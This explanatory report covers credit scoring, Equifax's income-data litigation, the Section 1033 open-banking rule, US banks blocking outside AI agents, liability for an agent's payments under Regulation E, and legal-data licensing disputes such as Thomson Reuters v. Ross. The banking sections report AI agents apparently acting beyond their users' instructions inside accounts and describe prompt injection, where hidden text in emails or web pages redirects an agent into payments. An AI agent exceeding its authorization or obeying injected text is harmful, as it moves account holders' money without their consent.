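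VantageScore's share of newly securitized mortgages then rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to the company's own figures, reported by Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. The jump may overstate the trend, because Bolivar gives a share of more than 9% for the pilot period. Once (2026), in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, reports an industry veteran's warning that the score is far from becoming standard. Full adoption of FICO 10T is due in September 2028.

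A buyer's agent that has only one of a borrower's credit scores may recommend the wrong lender or misstate the likely fees, because the scores can differ. United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, has seen borrowers with both a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

The new competition does not extend to the credit files, because VantageScore runs on the same three bureaus' records. A lender that chooses it must request it from all three. In a joint letter, *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026), the National Consumers League and other consumer groups object that the bureaus now control the data, the reports' prices and FICO's main competitor. They also accuse the bureaus of cutting VantageScore's price to about $1 at the same time to undercut outsiders. The bureaus own VantageScore jointly, so a simultaneous price cut is weak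 evidence that they are trying to drive FICO out, and lenders benefit from the lower price in the meantime.

The letter's point about the reports is stronger. A lender that saves $9 on each of three scores saves $27 per borrower, or $54 for a couple, which is a modest part of a bill of more than $200. Pulte has called the bureaus "cartel-like", and their trade group replied that they operate legally and that three reports protect the industry (Sinnock, 2026, *Pulte*). FHFA has considered letting lenders use one or two reports instead of three. That could put pressure on the bureaus' prices, but a lender could also miss a debt that appears in only one file.

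### The Work Number

Credit files do not show income, but Equifax also has a strong position in income data. It runs The Work Number, a database of job and pay records from employers and payroll companies. Lenders use it to check what applicants say they earn.

Two mortgage companies, Greystone Mortgage and First Financial Lending, sued Equifax in 2024. They say Equifax signed exclusive, multiyear deals with payroll companies and large employers, and bought potential competitors. They claim that Equifax exclusively controls 40% of payroll data, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Lenders Sue Equifax Alleging Antitrust Violations*. XM reports that, according to the lenders, rivals therefore could not build databases large enough to compete. Equifax has defended its platform and is contesting the suit.

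In February 2025 Judge John Murphy refused to dismiss Greystone's monopolization case against Equifax. He found it plausible that Equifax had used exclusive deals to build a "moat" around the data and had charged more than a competitive market would allow, according to MLex's *Equifax denied motion to dismiss Greystone US monopolization claims* (2025). Equifax then tried to move the dispute to private arbitration under a clause it had added to its user agreement after the lawsuit began. Murphy rejected this in February 2026 as "too clever by half", according to Law360's *GREYSTONE MORTGAGE, INC. et al v. EQUIFAX WORKFORCE SOLUTIONS LLC et al*. The case remains a proposed class action in federal court, and neither ruling decided whether Equifax broke the law.

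The consultancy Fideres compared state governments' contracts and found that average fees were 51% higher in states where Equifax had no competitor. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but those states may differ in other ways, such as how many checks they buy. Fideres also encourages state attorneys general to consider suing.

A worker can get a free copy of their Work Number record because the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers that database. But a worker's consent does not release a payroll company from an exclusive contract with Equifax, so the exclusivity protects Equifax's sales rather than the worker's privacy. The worker can get around the contract by giving the agent recent pay stubs or by using a service such as Argyle, which collects pay records after the worker logs in to a payroll account.

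## Must a bank let a customer's AI agent into the account?

A US bank can currently block a customer's AI agent from the account, even if the customer wants to let it in. Congress gave consumers a right to their own financial data in 2010. In 2024 a federal regulator wrote a rule that would make banks share the data with companies the customer chooses, but a court has put it on hold. So banks mostly set the terms of access by contract, and in October 2026 news outlets reported that several of the largest banks were blocking outside agents.

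### What the 2024 rule would require

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires a provider of a consumer financial product to give the consumer, on request, the information it holds about that product in a usable electronic form. Congress left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which published them in October 2024 as *Personal Financial Data Rights*.

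The rule covers credit cards and everyday deposit accounts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the CFPB began with these because most consumer spending flows through them. The rule does not cover mortgages, car loans or student loans. A home buyer's agent could see $600 a month leave the checking account for a car and a student loan, but it could not demand the loan balances from those lenders. Banks and credit unions with $850 million or less in assets are exempt, so the rule might not help a customer of a small credit union.

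A covered bank would have to supply the account balance and at least 24 months of transactions, including pending ones. It would also have to supply enough information for another company to start a payment from the account. The rule does not govern the payment after it starts.

To use this access, the maker of an AI agent would have to become an "authorized third party" by telling the customer in a separate disclosure what data it wants and why, promising to respect the rule's limits, and getting the customer's express informed consent. It could then collect and use only the data it reasonably needs to provide the service. Selling the data or using it for targeted advertising would not count as part of the service.

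Permission lasts at most a year. If a buyer authorizes an agent on March 1, the agent's maker must get a new authorization by the next March 1 or stop collecting data. An agent its user has forgotten would lose access automatically, but the maker of a useful one would have to ask again every year.

Banks could not charge the customer or the authorized company for the data. They could refuse a company over a specific security risk, if they applied the same standard to others. They would have to block the use of customers' own passwords in the developer interface, the API that the rule requires banks to provide. An agent that logs in with its user's password is therefore not using the access that the rule guarantees.

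### Is a chosen company a "consumer"?

Section 1033 gives the right to a "consumer", which the Dodd-Frank Act defines as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company authorized to act for someone else. Software is not a legal person, so the dispute is about whether the company behind it qualifies.

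Data aggregators and the apps they serve say the definition covers them. They argue that a company that fetches a customer's records with consent is acting on the customer's behalf, and that the definition requires no closer relationship. They can also point to the law's purpose, since customers could already read their transactions on the bank's website in 2010 and a right to do only that would have added little.

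Banks reply that Congress wrote the law for consumers, not middlemen, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. On the narrow reading, "representative" takes its meaning from the words next to it, "agent" and "trustee". A trustee and most legal agents must put the individual's interests first, while an aggregator serves thousands of apps and earns its money from them.

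The narrow reading would exclude most makers of AI agents, because few would accept a legal duty of loyalty to each user. The concern behind it is reasonable, since a maker may earn commissions from the lenders the agent recommends. But the 2024 rule already addresses part of that problem by limiting how companies use the data. If the banks win, customers could still download their records and give them to an agent, but they would lose the automatic updates that make an agent useful for monitoring an account.

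### The lawsuit and the rewrite

Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finalized the rule. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB told the court that it too considered the rule unlawful. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) reports that the CFPB changed course again on July 29, asking to pause the case and promising an "accelerated" rewrite, possibly because aggregators and apps had lobbied it after some banks announced large fees. In August, the CFPB asked the public in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) who should count as a representative, whether banks may charge fees, and whether the rule protects security and privacy well enough.

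On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves of the federal court in eastern Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it. He found that the rule probably exceeded the CFPB's authority and was arbitrary. The order also suspended the compliance dates, so the largest banks did not have to start complying on April 1, 2026, as scheduled. The CFPB and a trade group for financial technology companies both appealed, but the Sixth Circuit paused the appeals on March 30, 2026, to await the new rule.

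The CFPB's timetable then depended on its budget. In late 2025 the bureau expected to run out of money within months, and Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* explains that the bureau considered issuing an interim rule without first asking for public comment. By late January it had received $145 million and returned to the ordinary procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

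On August 6, 2026, the CFPB sent a proposed rule to the White House for review, normally one of the last steps before publication. The proposal was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide by Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing software to banks. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, but a review can last longer. After publication, the public typically has 60 days to comment.

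As of October, the text of the new rule was not public, so it was unclear how the rule would treat AI agents. The question about representatives matters most for AI agents, because a narrow definition of "representative" could end their makers' claim to the data. The CFPB reportedly plans to let banks charge fees once they have answered a certain number of requests for free. Consumer Finance Monitor expects most of the other obligations to survive in some form (*CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The dispute will probably return to court. Experts told Berry (*CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026) that either banks or financial technology companies would sue, depending on the details of the fees.

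#### Could the states step in?

Consumer Finance Monitor raises the possibility that state officials will try to enforce the 2024 rule themselves, since the court's ban on enforcement names only the CFPB. But the court also suspended the compliance dates, so banks could answer that they have not yet missed a deadline.

New York legislators introduced a bill in March 2026 that would ban access fees, cover all consumer financial products and small-business accounts, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. An agent can make thousands of requests in minutes, so a bank that wrongly blocked an agent could face very large penalties. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in October. If either passes, banks may argue that federal banking law overrides the ban on fees.

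### JPMorgan's fees

The fee dispute became urgent in July 2025, when JPMorgan sent aggregators a list of prices for data they had been getting for free. Forbes reported that Plaid would have paid about $300 million a year at those prices, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. The two companies agreed on a price that September but haven't disclosed it. CNBC reported that by November JPMorgan had contracts with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the data requests it received, and that it had accepted less than it first asked for.

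JPMorgan argues that it should be able to recover what it spends building and protecting the systems that aggregators use. According to an internal memo obtained by CNBC, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and only 13% of them were tied to a customer making a transaction at the time. The other 1.64 billion or so were background requests. Plaid responded that apps commonly refresh data while the customer is away, with the customer's authorization. A low-balance alert, for example, is little use if it works only while the customer has the app open.

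Plaid also rejects the cost argument. In comments to the CFPB, quoted in Vixio's *US Open Banking Rule Highlights Industry Divisions Over Data And Fees*, it said that banks had insisted on the technology they now want to charge for, and called fees a "competition-killing weapon". The payments company Wise objected that a fee turns a legal right into "a paid privilege".

At June's rate, JPMorgan would receive about 22.7 billion requests a year. If Plaid had made all of them, $300 million would come to 1.3 cents per request. Other aggregators made some of them, so Plaid's average price would have been higher. JPMorgan's cost per request is not public, so the available figures are not enough to tell whether that price is cost recovery or a markup.

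JPMorgan also has commercial reasons to set a high price. Apps use account data to offer competing loans and budgeting tools, and to let customers pay merchants directly from a bank account. Those payments can replace card purchases, on which the bank earns fees. A charge above cost would hold back these services.

Fees per request would affect AI agents more than most apps. Suppose a bank had to answer 100 requests per customer each month for free and could then charge one cent each. An agent that checks the account daily would make about 30 requests a month, all free. One that checks hourly to catch fraud or avoid an overdraft would make about 720 and incur $6.20 in fees, a large part of a typical subscription. The size of the free allowance could therefore determine which kinds of agent are affordable. The planned rule would reportedly still require banks to supply the data, so they could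 not respond to a limit on fees by refusing access, as the database owner did in the earlier fee-cap example.

### The October 2026 restrictions

On JPMorgan's quarterly earnings call on October 13, 2026, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, because the risk to customers and the bank was too great. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said on the same call that JPMorgan blocks some services that use customers' shared login details to let agents move money, and called the method insecure. The bank said it was working on a safer one.

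The same month, Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his company was also blocking agents it had not authorized. He gets a daily count of the blocks and said "it's not many".

On October 22, the news site Axios reported that major banks had found outside agents operating inside customers' accounts. Some of the agents had apparently tried to do things their users had not asked for. In the cases Axios described, customers had given the agents their login details, though many banks require customers to sign in themselves. Some agents had also contacted banks' call centers. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that banks were changing their terms of service in response.

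| Company | Reported restriction | What it said it had detected |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks some credential-sharing services that let agents move money | No specific incident made public |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents it has not authorized | A small number of agents each day |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | No rogue agents, according to its spokesperson |
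| Bank of America and Wells Fargo | Axios named them among banks responding to the risk | No specific incident made public |

The evidence that agents had gone beyond their instructions is thin. Axios relied on unnamed people and did not say that each bank it named had confirmed an incident. EconoTimes notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A bank would find it hard to tell whether an odd transfer was the agent's mistake or what the customer wanted, because it sees the payment but not the customer's instructions to the agent.

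The evidence for the blocks themselves is better, because executives at JPMorgan and Schwab described theirs openly. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cites two people familiar with the situation, who said major banks were stopping agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions. When a customer shares a login with an agent, banks typically flag and block the resulting transactions.

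Some banks were allowing or considering view-only connections, through which an agent can see an account but not start a transaction. Axios gave the personal finance program Quicken as an example. ChatGPT's link through Plaid is also view-only. Customers could still download a statement and upload it to an agent.

### Reading an account and moving money

Security is a strong reason to limit agents that move money. A wrong payment may be impossible to recover, especially if it was sent by wire or instant transfer. An agent can misread an instruction, or a criminal can hide text in an email or web page that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require a stolen password because the agent is already logged in.

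When an agent only reads the account, the security argument for blocking it depends on how it connects. A shared password usually lets the agent make payments too, and the bank cannot limit it to reading. With a modern API connection, the customer signs in on the bank's own page, and the bank gives the outside company a token, a digital key that can be limited to reading. The customer can cancel the token without changing the password. A bank that offers such a connection on reasonable terms has good grounds to block shared passwords, even for agents that only read. If it offers no such connection, blocking shared passwords cuts the customer's agent off entirely.

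View-only access still carries a privacy risk, because two years of transactions can reveal a person's health, religion and debts. But the risk is much the same for an AI agent as for an ordinary budgeting app, so it is a weak reason for a bank to treat them differently.

The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would prevent banks from blocking aggregators that log in with a customer's password, unless the customer opted out. Aggregators would have to offer that choice and warn customers of the risks of sharing a login. The bill concerns data collection, so it would not obviously require banks to accept payments that an agent makes. But the same password gives access to both data and payments, so a bank that wanted to refuse an agent's payments would have to let it log in and then find a way to block them.

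Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. Suppose a customer keeps $20,000 in a checking account that pays almost no interest, while another bank offers 4%. An agent that moved the money would earn the customer about $800 a year, and the first bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Most people never bother to switch, but an agent could do it every time rates change. Wurster's explanation combines the security and commercial motives. He said Schwab wants control over "authentication and the experience", and whoever controls the experience also determines which products the customer sees.

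So far the October restrictions fit the security explanation better. They mainly limited shared passwords and transactions, and at least some banks left view-only access open, even though it also helps competitors find customers who could get a better rate. The fees are harder to explain as a security measure, because charging for a secure connection doesn't make the data safer and may push small developers back toward shared passwords.

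The safer method JPMorgan has promised will be a better test of its motives. The bank could let an outside agent prepare a payment, then ask the customer to approve the amount and recipient in the bank's own app. It could also cap the amount an agent can send, or allow payments only to people the customer has paid before. If JPMorgan let its own assistant move money under these controls but refused outside agents that accepted the same ones, security would not explain the refusal.

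The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity does not help agents much here, because it did not require any site to admit them.

### Who bears the loss from an agent's payment?

If a thief takes money from a bank account electronically, the bank usually bears most of the loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its rule, Regulation E, limit the customer's share to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that a card or password was lost or stolen. After that the limit is $500. If the customer doesn't report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the payment. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, does not raise the limits.

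These protections apply only to "unauthorized" transfers, which someone other than the customer starts without authority and which bring the customer no benefit. Regulation E excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the customer is liable for the full amount if someone given access, such as a relative or coworker, goes beyond what the customer allowed.

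Suppose a user gives an agent their bank password and asks it to pay $600 toward a loan, but the agent sends $6,000. If the law treats the agent like the coworker, the user cannot recover the loss from the bank. Banks appear to take this view. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a transaction cannot be considered unauthorized if the customer shared the login, and JPMorgan's executives warned that customers could be liable.

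The comparison with a coworker is imperfect because Regulation E refers to a "person" and an agent is software. A court might treat the agent's maker as the person who received the password, in which case the user would pay for the agent's mistake, as with a coworker. It might instead treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's Assistant. The user would then have started the payment themselves, so it would not be unauthorized and the user would still pay for the mistake.

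Prompt injection, in which a criminal plants hidden instructions on a web page for the agent to follow, makes the outcome much less certain. If a criminal tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it, the CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorized because the customer did not willingly hand over access. With prompt injection, the criminal may never get the password. The customer could argue that the criminal started the transfer by manipulating the agent. The bank could answer that the agent sent the money with access the customer had freely given it. No court appears to have settled the question.

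How the agent connects may also matter. A customer who signs in to the bank and then lets an agent work in the open browser window has not shared the password, and it is unclear whether this counts as giving the agent a means of access. A view-only token is simpler because it doesn't authorize payments. If a payment somehow went through it, the customer would have a strong case that the transfer was unauthorized.

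Federal law caps a credit cardholder's loss at $50 if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", but a user who gave an agent the card number may have trouble showing that the agent had none. Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities, so it would not help a Schwab customer whose agent bought the wrong stock. Regulation E can also place a bank's duties on a company that has no agreement with the bank but issues its own means of access to accounts there. An agent's maker could fall under that provision if it gave users its own payment card or code, but probably not if it only stored their existing passwords.

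A customer who stops trusting an agent should change the password and tell the bank directly that the agent may no longer make transfers. Deleting the app is not enough, because under Regulation E a customer who gave someone access is liable for that person's transfers until the customer notifies the bank.

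## Can a legal AI agent be built without Westlaw or LexisNexis?

A developer can build a useful legal AI agent without Westlaw or LexisNexis, and several companies have, because nobody owns the opinions of American courts. The publishers' own material is much harder to get. Thomson Reuters does not license Westlaw's editorial notes to competitors, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court held that a startup infringed copyright by training on them. Even court opinions can be hard to get, because an agent needs new ones promptly and the companies that supply them in bulk have been merging.

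### What the publishers add

If the home buyer's agent finds a 1998 decision about financing contingencies on Westlaw, the opinion comes with headnotes, which are short statements of each point of law written by editors. Each headnote links to the passage it describes. Westlaw sorts headnotes by topic in its Key Number System, which helps lawyers find cases on the same point even if the cases use different words. Its citator, KeyCite, flags overruled decisions. LexisNexis has its own headnotes and a citator called Shepard's. Both companies also sell treatises and practice guides.

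The Supreme Court held in 1888 that judges cannot claim copyright in what they write as judges. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), it applied the same principle to legislatures. The 2020 case concerned annotations in Georgia's official code, such as summaries of court decisions about each statute. LexisNexis prepared the annotations under a contract with a state commission, and the state claimed the copyright. Georgia sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, for putting the annotated code online.

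The Court ruled 5-4 for the nonprofit. It treated the commission as an arm of the legislature and held that lawmakers cannot claim legal authorship of what they produce in their official work, even if it lacks the force of law. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that a Georgian who read only the free, unannotated code would not learn that courts had struck down parts of some laws. An AI agent that reads only the statute can miss those rulings too.

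The *Georgia* decision does not make Westlaw's headnotes free to copy, because a private company's employees write them and have no power to make law. But in 1998 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright did not protect the page numbers in West's printed volumes, so rivals can use the citations that courts expect.

| Layer | Who writes it | Can a newcomer copy it? | Can a newcomer make its own? |
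|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and statutes | Courts and legislatures | Yes | Not needed, but collecting them takes work |
| Headnotes | The publisher's editors | Not if they are original | Yes, an AI model can summarize the opinions |
| Subject index | The publisher's editors | Risky, because the publisher claims copyright | Yes, with a different scheme |
| Citator signals | The publisher's editors and software | The fact that one case overruled another, yes; the publisher's assessments, uncertain | Yes, but errors are costly |
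| Treatises and guides | Lawyers and scholars | No | Only slowly |

### Collecting the opinions

Federal courts put their records on PACER, an online system that charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Opinions are free, but briefs and evidence are not. A developer that bought 500 filings of 12 pages each would pay $600. PACER waives the bill for anyone who spends $30 or less in a quarter, which helps a person following one lawsuit but not a company building a database. State courts publish their decisions separately.

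CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, collects federal and state opinions and lets developers query or download them. It also keeps copies of PACER documents that its users have bought and shared. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 6.7 million older decisions, and restrictions on their commercial use ended in 2024.

Free collections can support a working agent, but their gaps are hard to notice. A missing decision may be the one that overturned the buyer's 1998 case. Companies that sell legal research therefore often license a case law feed, which delivers new opinions in a consistent format.

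In one such contract that has become public, the legal research startup Ross Intelligence paid $900,000 in 2017 for Casemaker's database, plus $50,000 a year for updates, according to *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026). Casemaker later merged with its longtime competitor Fastcase, another independent supplier of case law, and Fastcase merged with the research company vLex in 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms and has its own AI products, bought the combined company for about $1 billion in November 2025.

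Ross shut down in 2021, but in June 2026 its cofounder Andrew Arruda told Clio that it was restarting and wanted the updates to resume. Ross says the update contract was only paused and has renewed automatically through 2029. Clio says Ross stopped paying in 2020 and then went silent for more than five years. In October, Clio sued for a ruling that it owes Ross nothing. Ambrogi notes that Clio is not challenging Ross's rights in the cases it already received. But those cases stop in January 2021, so without the updates, a relaunched Ross would need another source for more than five years of decisions.

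### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross began with three University of Toronto students who entered an IBM competition, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). They wanted software that would answer a legal question in plain language with relevant passages from court opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions to draw on, but it still had to teach its system which passages answered which questions.

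Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the 2025 trial court ruling published by FindLaw. Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase's drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question. The memos therefore gave Ross the wording of Westlaw's editors and their judgment about which part of an opinion supported the point.

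Ross's finished product returned quotations from opinions and did not show headnotes to customers. It wrote nothing new, so it was not generative AI. ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the appeals court that it had used 0.076% of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes, which comes to about 21,000.

#### Two rulings from the same judge

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. In December, Ross announced it would close because the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money, but it kept fighting the case.

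The case depended partly on fair use, a defense that lets people use copyrighted work without permission. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury (Skadden, *In AI Training Case Brought by Thomson Reuters, Court Denies Summary Judgment*, 2023). He thought Ross's use might be transformative if its research platform served a different purpose from Westlaw. He also left open whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data.

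Bibas reversed himself in February 2025, before any trial. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that LegalEase had copied 2,243 of the headnotes rather than the opinions. He held that headnotes could be original because an editor chooses what to keep from a long opinion, as a sculptor chooses what to cut from marble.

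Bibas also rejected the fair use defense. The nature of the headnotes and the amount taken favored Ross, but Bibas gave more weight to Ross's commercial purpose and the harm to Thomson Reuters's markets. *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (Sookman, 2025) quotes his view that the original market was "obvious: legal-research platforms". The second market was data for training legal AI.

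#### The appeal

At oral argument on June 11, 2026, the three Third Circuit judges spent much of the time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026). Six nonprofit and commercial legal research platforms had filed a brief supporting Ross. They argued that a headnote can contain almost nothing original because its purpose is to describe a point of law faithfully, and that editors copy many headnotes word for word from the opinions, according to Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025).

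The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes had the small amount of creativity that *Feist* requires. Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw, advertised against it at similar prices and won over some of Westlaw's law firm customers, so the court considered the two companies' purposes much the same.

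It also accepted that a market for licensing headnotes as training data is developing, though Thomson Reuters doesn't license them to anyone, as LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026) points out. This reasoning helps owners that want to keep rivals out, because they can refuse to license their data and then count the lost license fees as harm. The ruling would still make sense without this reasoning, because Ross was selling a substitute for Westlaw itself.

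Critics have focused on the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says in the rest of its title that the court "Gets Merger Wrong". The objection is strongest for short headnotes on simple points. For example, there are few ways to accurately summarize a holding that a buyer must give notice within ten days. The objection is weaker for a headnote that condenses several pages, and the 2,243 headnotes in this case all differed noticeably from the opinions.

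On December 2, the full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers said they would ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). The appeal covered only part of the dispute, so the trial court in Delaware still has some issues to decide.

#### What the ruling means for other agents

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of a copyright owners' group that the reasoning also threatens makers of generative models. The Third Circuit was more cautious, noting that Ross's tool was not generative. Its decision binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot trained on headnotes among billions of other texts could argue that the chatbot's purpose differs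 from Westlaw's, but that argument would be much harder to make for a legal research agent trained on them.

The ruling leaves developers free to use the opinions. It also matters less for training than it would have a decade ago. Ross paid a contractor for human-written memos, and headnotes gave the contractor an easy way to frame the questions. Today a developer can have a language model read the opinions and write the questions.

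Ross also accused Thomson Reuters of violating antitrust law by tying Westlaw's case law database to its search tools, so that customers who wanted one had to buy the other. Law360's *AI Co.'s Antitrust Claims Against Thomson Reuters Tossed* reports that this claim, the last of several counterclaims, failed because Ross had not shown that the database and the tools were separate products. The judge added that Ross had not properly defined the market. He did not decide whether Thomson Reuters had to license Westlaw to a competitor.

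### Fastcase v. Alexi: what an old license allows

Alexi, a Toronto company, took the safer approach of licensing its case law but still lost access. It originally sold legal memos answering customers' questions, which its staff researched with the help of AI. In December 2021 it licensed US opinions from Fastcase, with daily updates. By 2025 Alexi was selling a chat-based AI research platform, and Fastcase was about to become part of Clio.

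LawSites' *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) describes the suit Fastcase filed that November. The argument over the court opinions depends on a few phrases in the contract and has little to do with copyright, since nobody owns the opinions. The contract allows use for "internal research purposes" but forbids use "for commercial purposes" or for anything "competitive with Fastcase". LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week* (2026) explains how each side interprets those phrases.

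| Question | Fastcase | Alexi |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chat product "internal research"? | No, because customers now direct the research themselves | Yes, because only Alexi's software queries the data, on Alexi's systems |
| Is the use "commercial"? | Yes, because it powers a paid subscription | Not in the sense meant, because Fastcase knew that Alexi sold its memos for profit |
| Does Alexi compete with Fastcase? | Yes, both sell legal research | No, Alexi writes analysis and does not offer a searchable database |
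| Could Alexi show customers the full text of cases? | No, the contract barred copying and distribution without consent | Yes, a Fastcase executive allowed it, and Fastcase did not object for years |
| Did Fastcase end the contract properly? | Yes, it gave 30 days' notice and Alexi changed nothing | No, its notice was too vague to act on |

Alexi has a good point about "commercial purposes", because if the phrase covered every paid product, the license would have been useless to Alexi from the first day. The contract also does not require a human to do the research, so automation alone should not breach it. Alexi is more vulnerable on its display of full-text cases, because a customer who opens an opinion on Alexi's site gets something close to what Fastcase sells. Most of the court filings are heavily redacted, so unseen evidence about what the parties understood in 2021 could change this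 assessment.

Alexi says the real reason for the dispute is a clause that would let any company that bought Alexi also buy Fastcase's whole archive, without restrictions. It claims Clio discovered this clause while buying vLex, and that Fastcase's founder asked Alexi to give up the clause without compensation and warned of "trouble" if it refused. Fastcase, vLex and Clio deny that this was the motive and argue that motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

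Fastcase stopped the daily updates on December 3, 2025. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that Judge Richard Leon refused to order Alexi's access restored because its claimed harm was "primarily economic". The ruling shows how weak a developer's position is while a lawsuit is pending. Courts usually assume that money can make up for economic harm later, but an agent without new case law becomes less reliable every day.

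Leon heard arguments on the contract claims on July 8, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled since. Fastcase has asked for the destruction of Alexi's trained data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. Developers that sign a data license now can avoid some of these questions if the license defines AI use, lists the products it covers and sets out what happens if either company changes owners.

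### How companies get legal data now

Alexi told the court that neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis licenses its database for outside AI providers' software to query, except for LexisNexis's arrangement with the legal AI company Harvey. Alexi described that arrangement as exclusive, according to LawSites' *Alexi Fires Back at Fastcase Lawsuit With Counterclaims Alleging Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026). LexisNexis and Harvey announced an alliance in June 2025 that brings LexisNexis's case law, statutes and Shepard's signals into Harvey. LexisNexis's parent company, RELX, had invested in Harvey through its venture fund earlier that year. Alexi has an interest in making the market look closed, so its account of other companies' contracts warrants some caution.

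In a press release, Alexi (2026) said that the vLex and Fastcase database is one of only three comprehensive collections of US case law. The other two are presumably Westlaw and LexisNexis. If that is right, Clio bought the only one available to most AI developers. However, the count leaves out free collections, and many agents may not need a comprehensive one.

The publishers also sell their own agents. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext and its AI assistant, CoCounsel, for $650 million in 2023, and in 2026 it introduced a model called Thomson, trained so far on less than 10% of the company's content. On October 1, 2026, a California law firm filed a proposed class action, calling the Casetext purchase a "killer acquisition". According to Law360 Pulse's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal*, the firm says Thomson Reuters shut down Casetext's research platform to remove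 a growing rival to Westlaw.

Other companies are building the missing layers themselves. Filevine, which makes software for law firms, launched its own citator in September 2026. Its chief executive says it performs at least as well as the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters citators (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*). The Swedish company Legora plans one too and is hiring a team of attorney-editors, which suggests that it does not expect software to do the work alone (Law360, *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*). Harvey now also connects, through the court data company PacerPro, to the filings from a law firm's own past and current cases.

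### Do the publishers' additions make better agents?

The first major test of the publishers' AI tools is now mainly of historical interest because the models behind those tools are long out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested three commercial tools and GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to a legal database, on 202 legal questions. Some questions contained a false premise, and others depended on a particular date or jurisdiction. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it.

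| Tool | Publisher | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Thomson Reuters | 17% |
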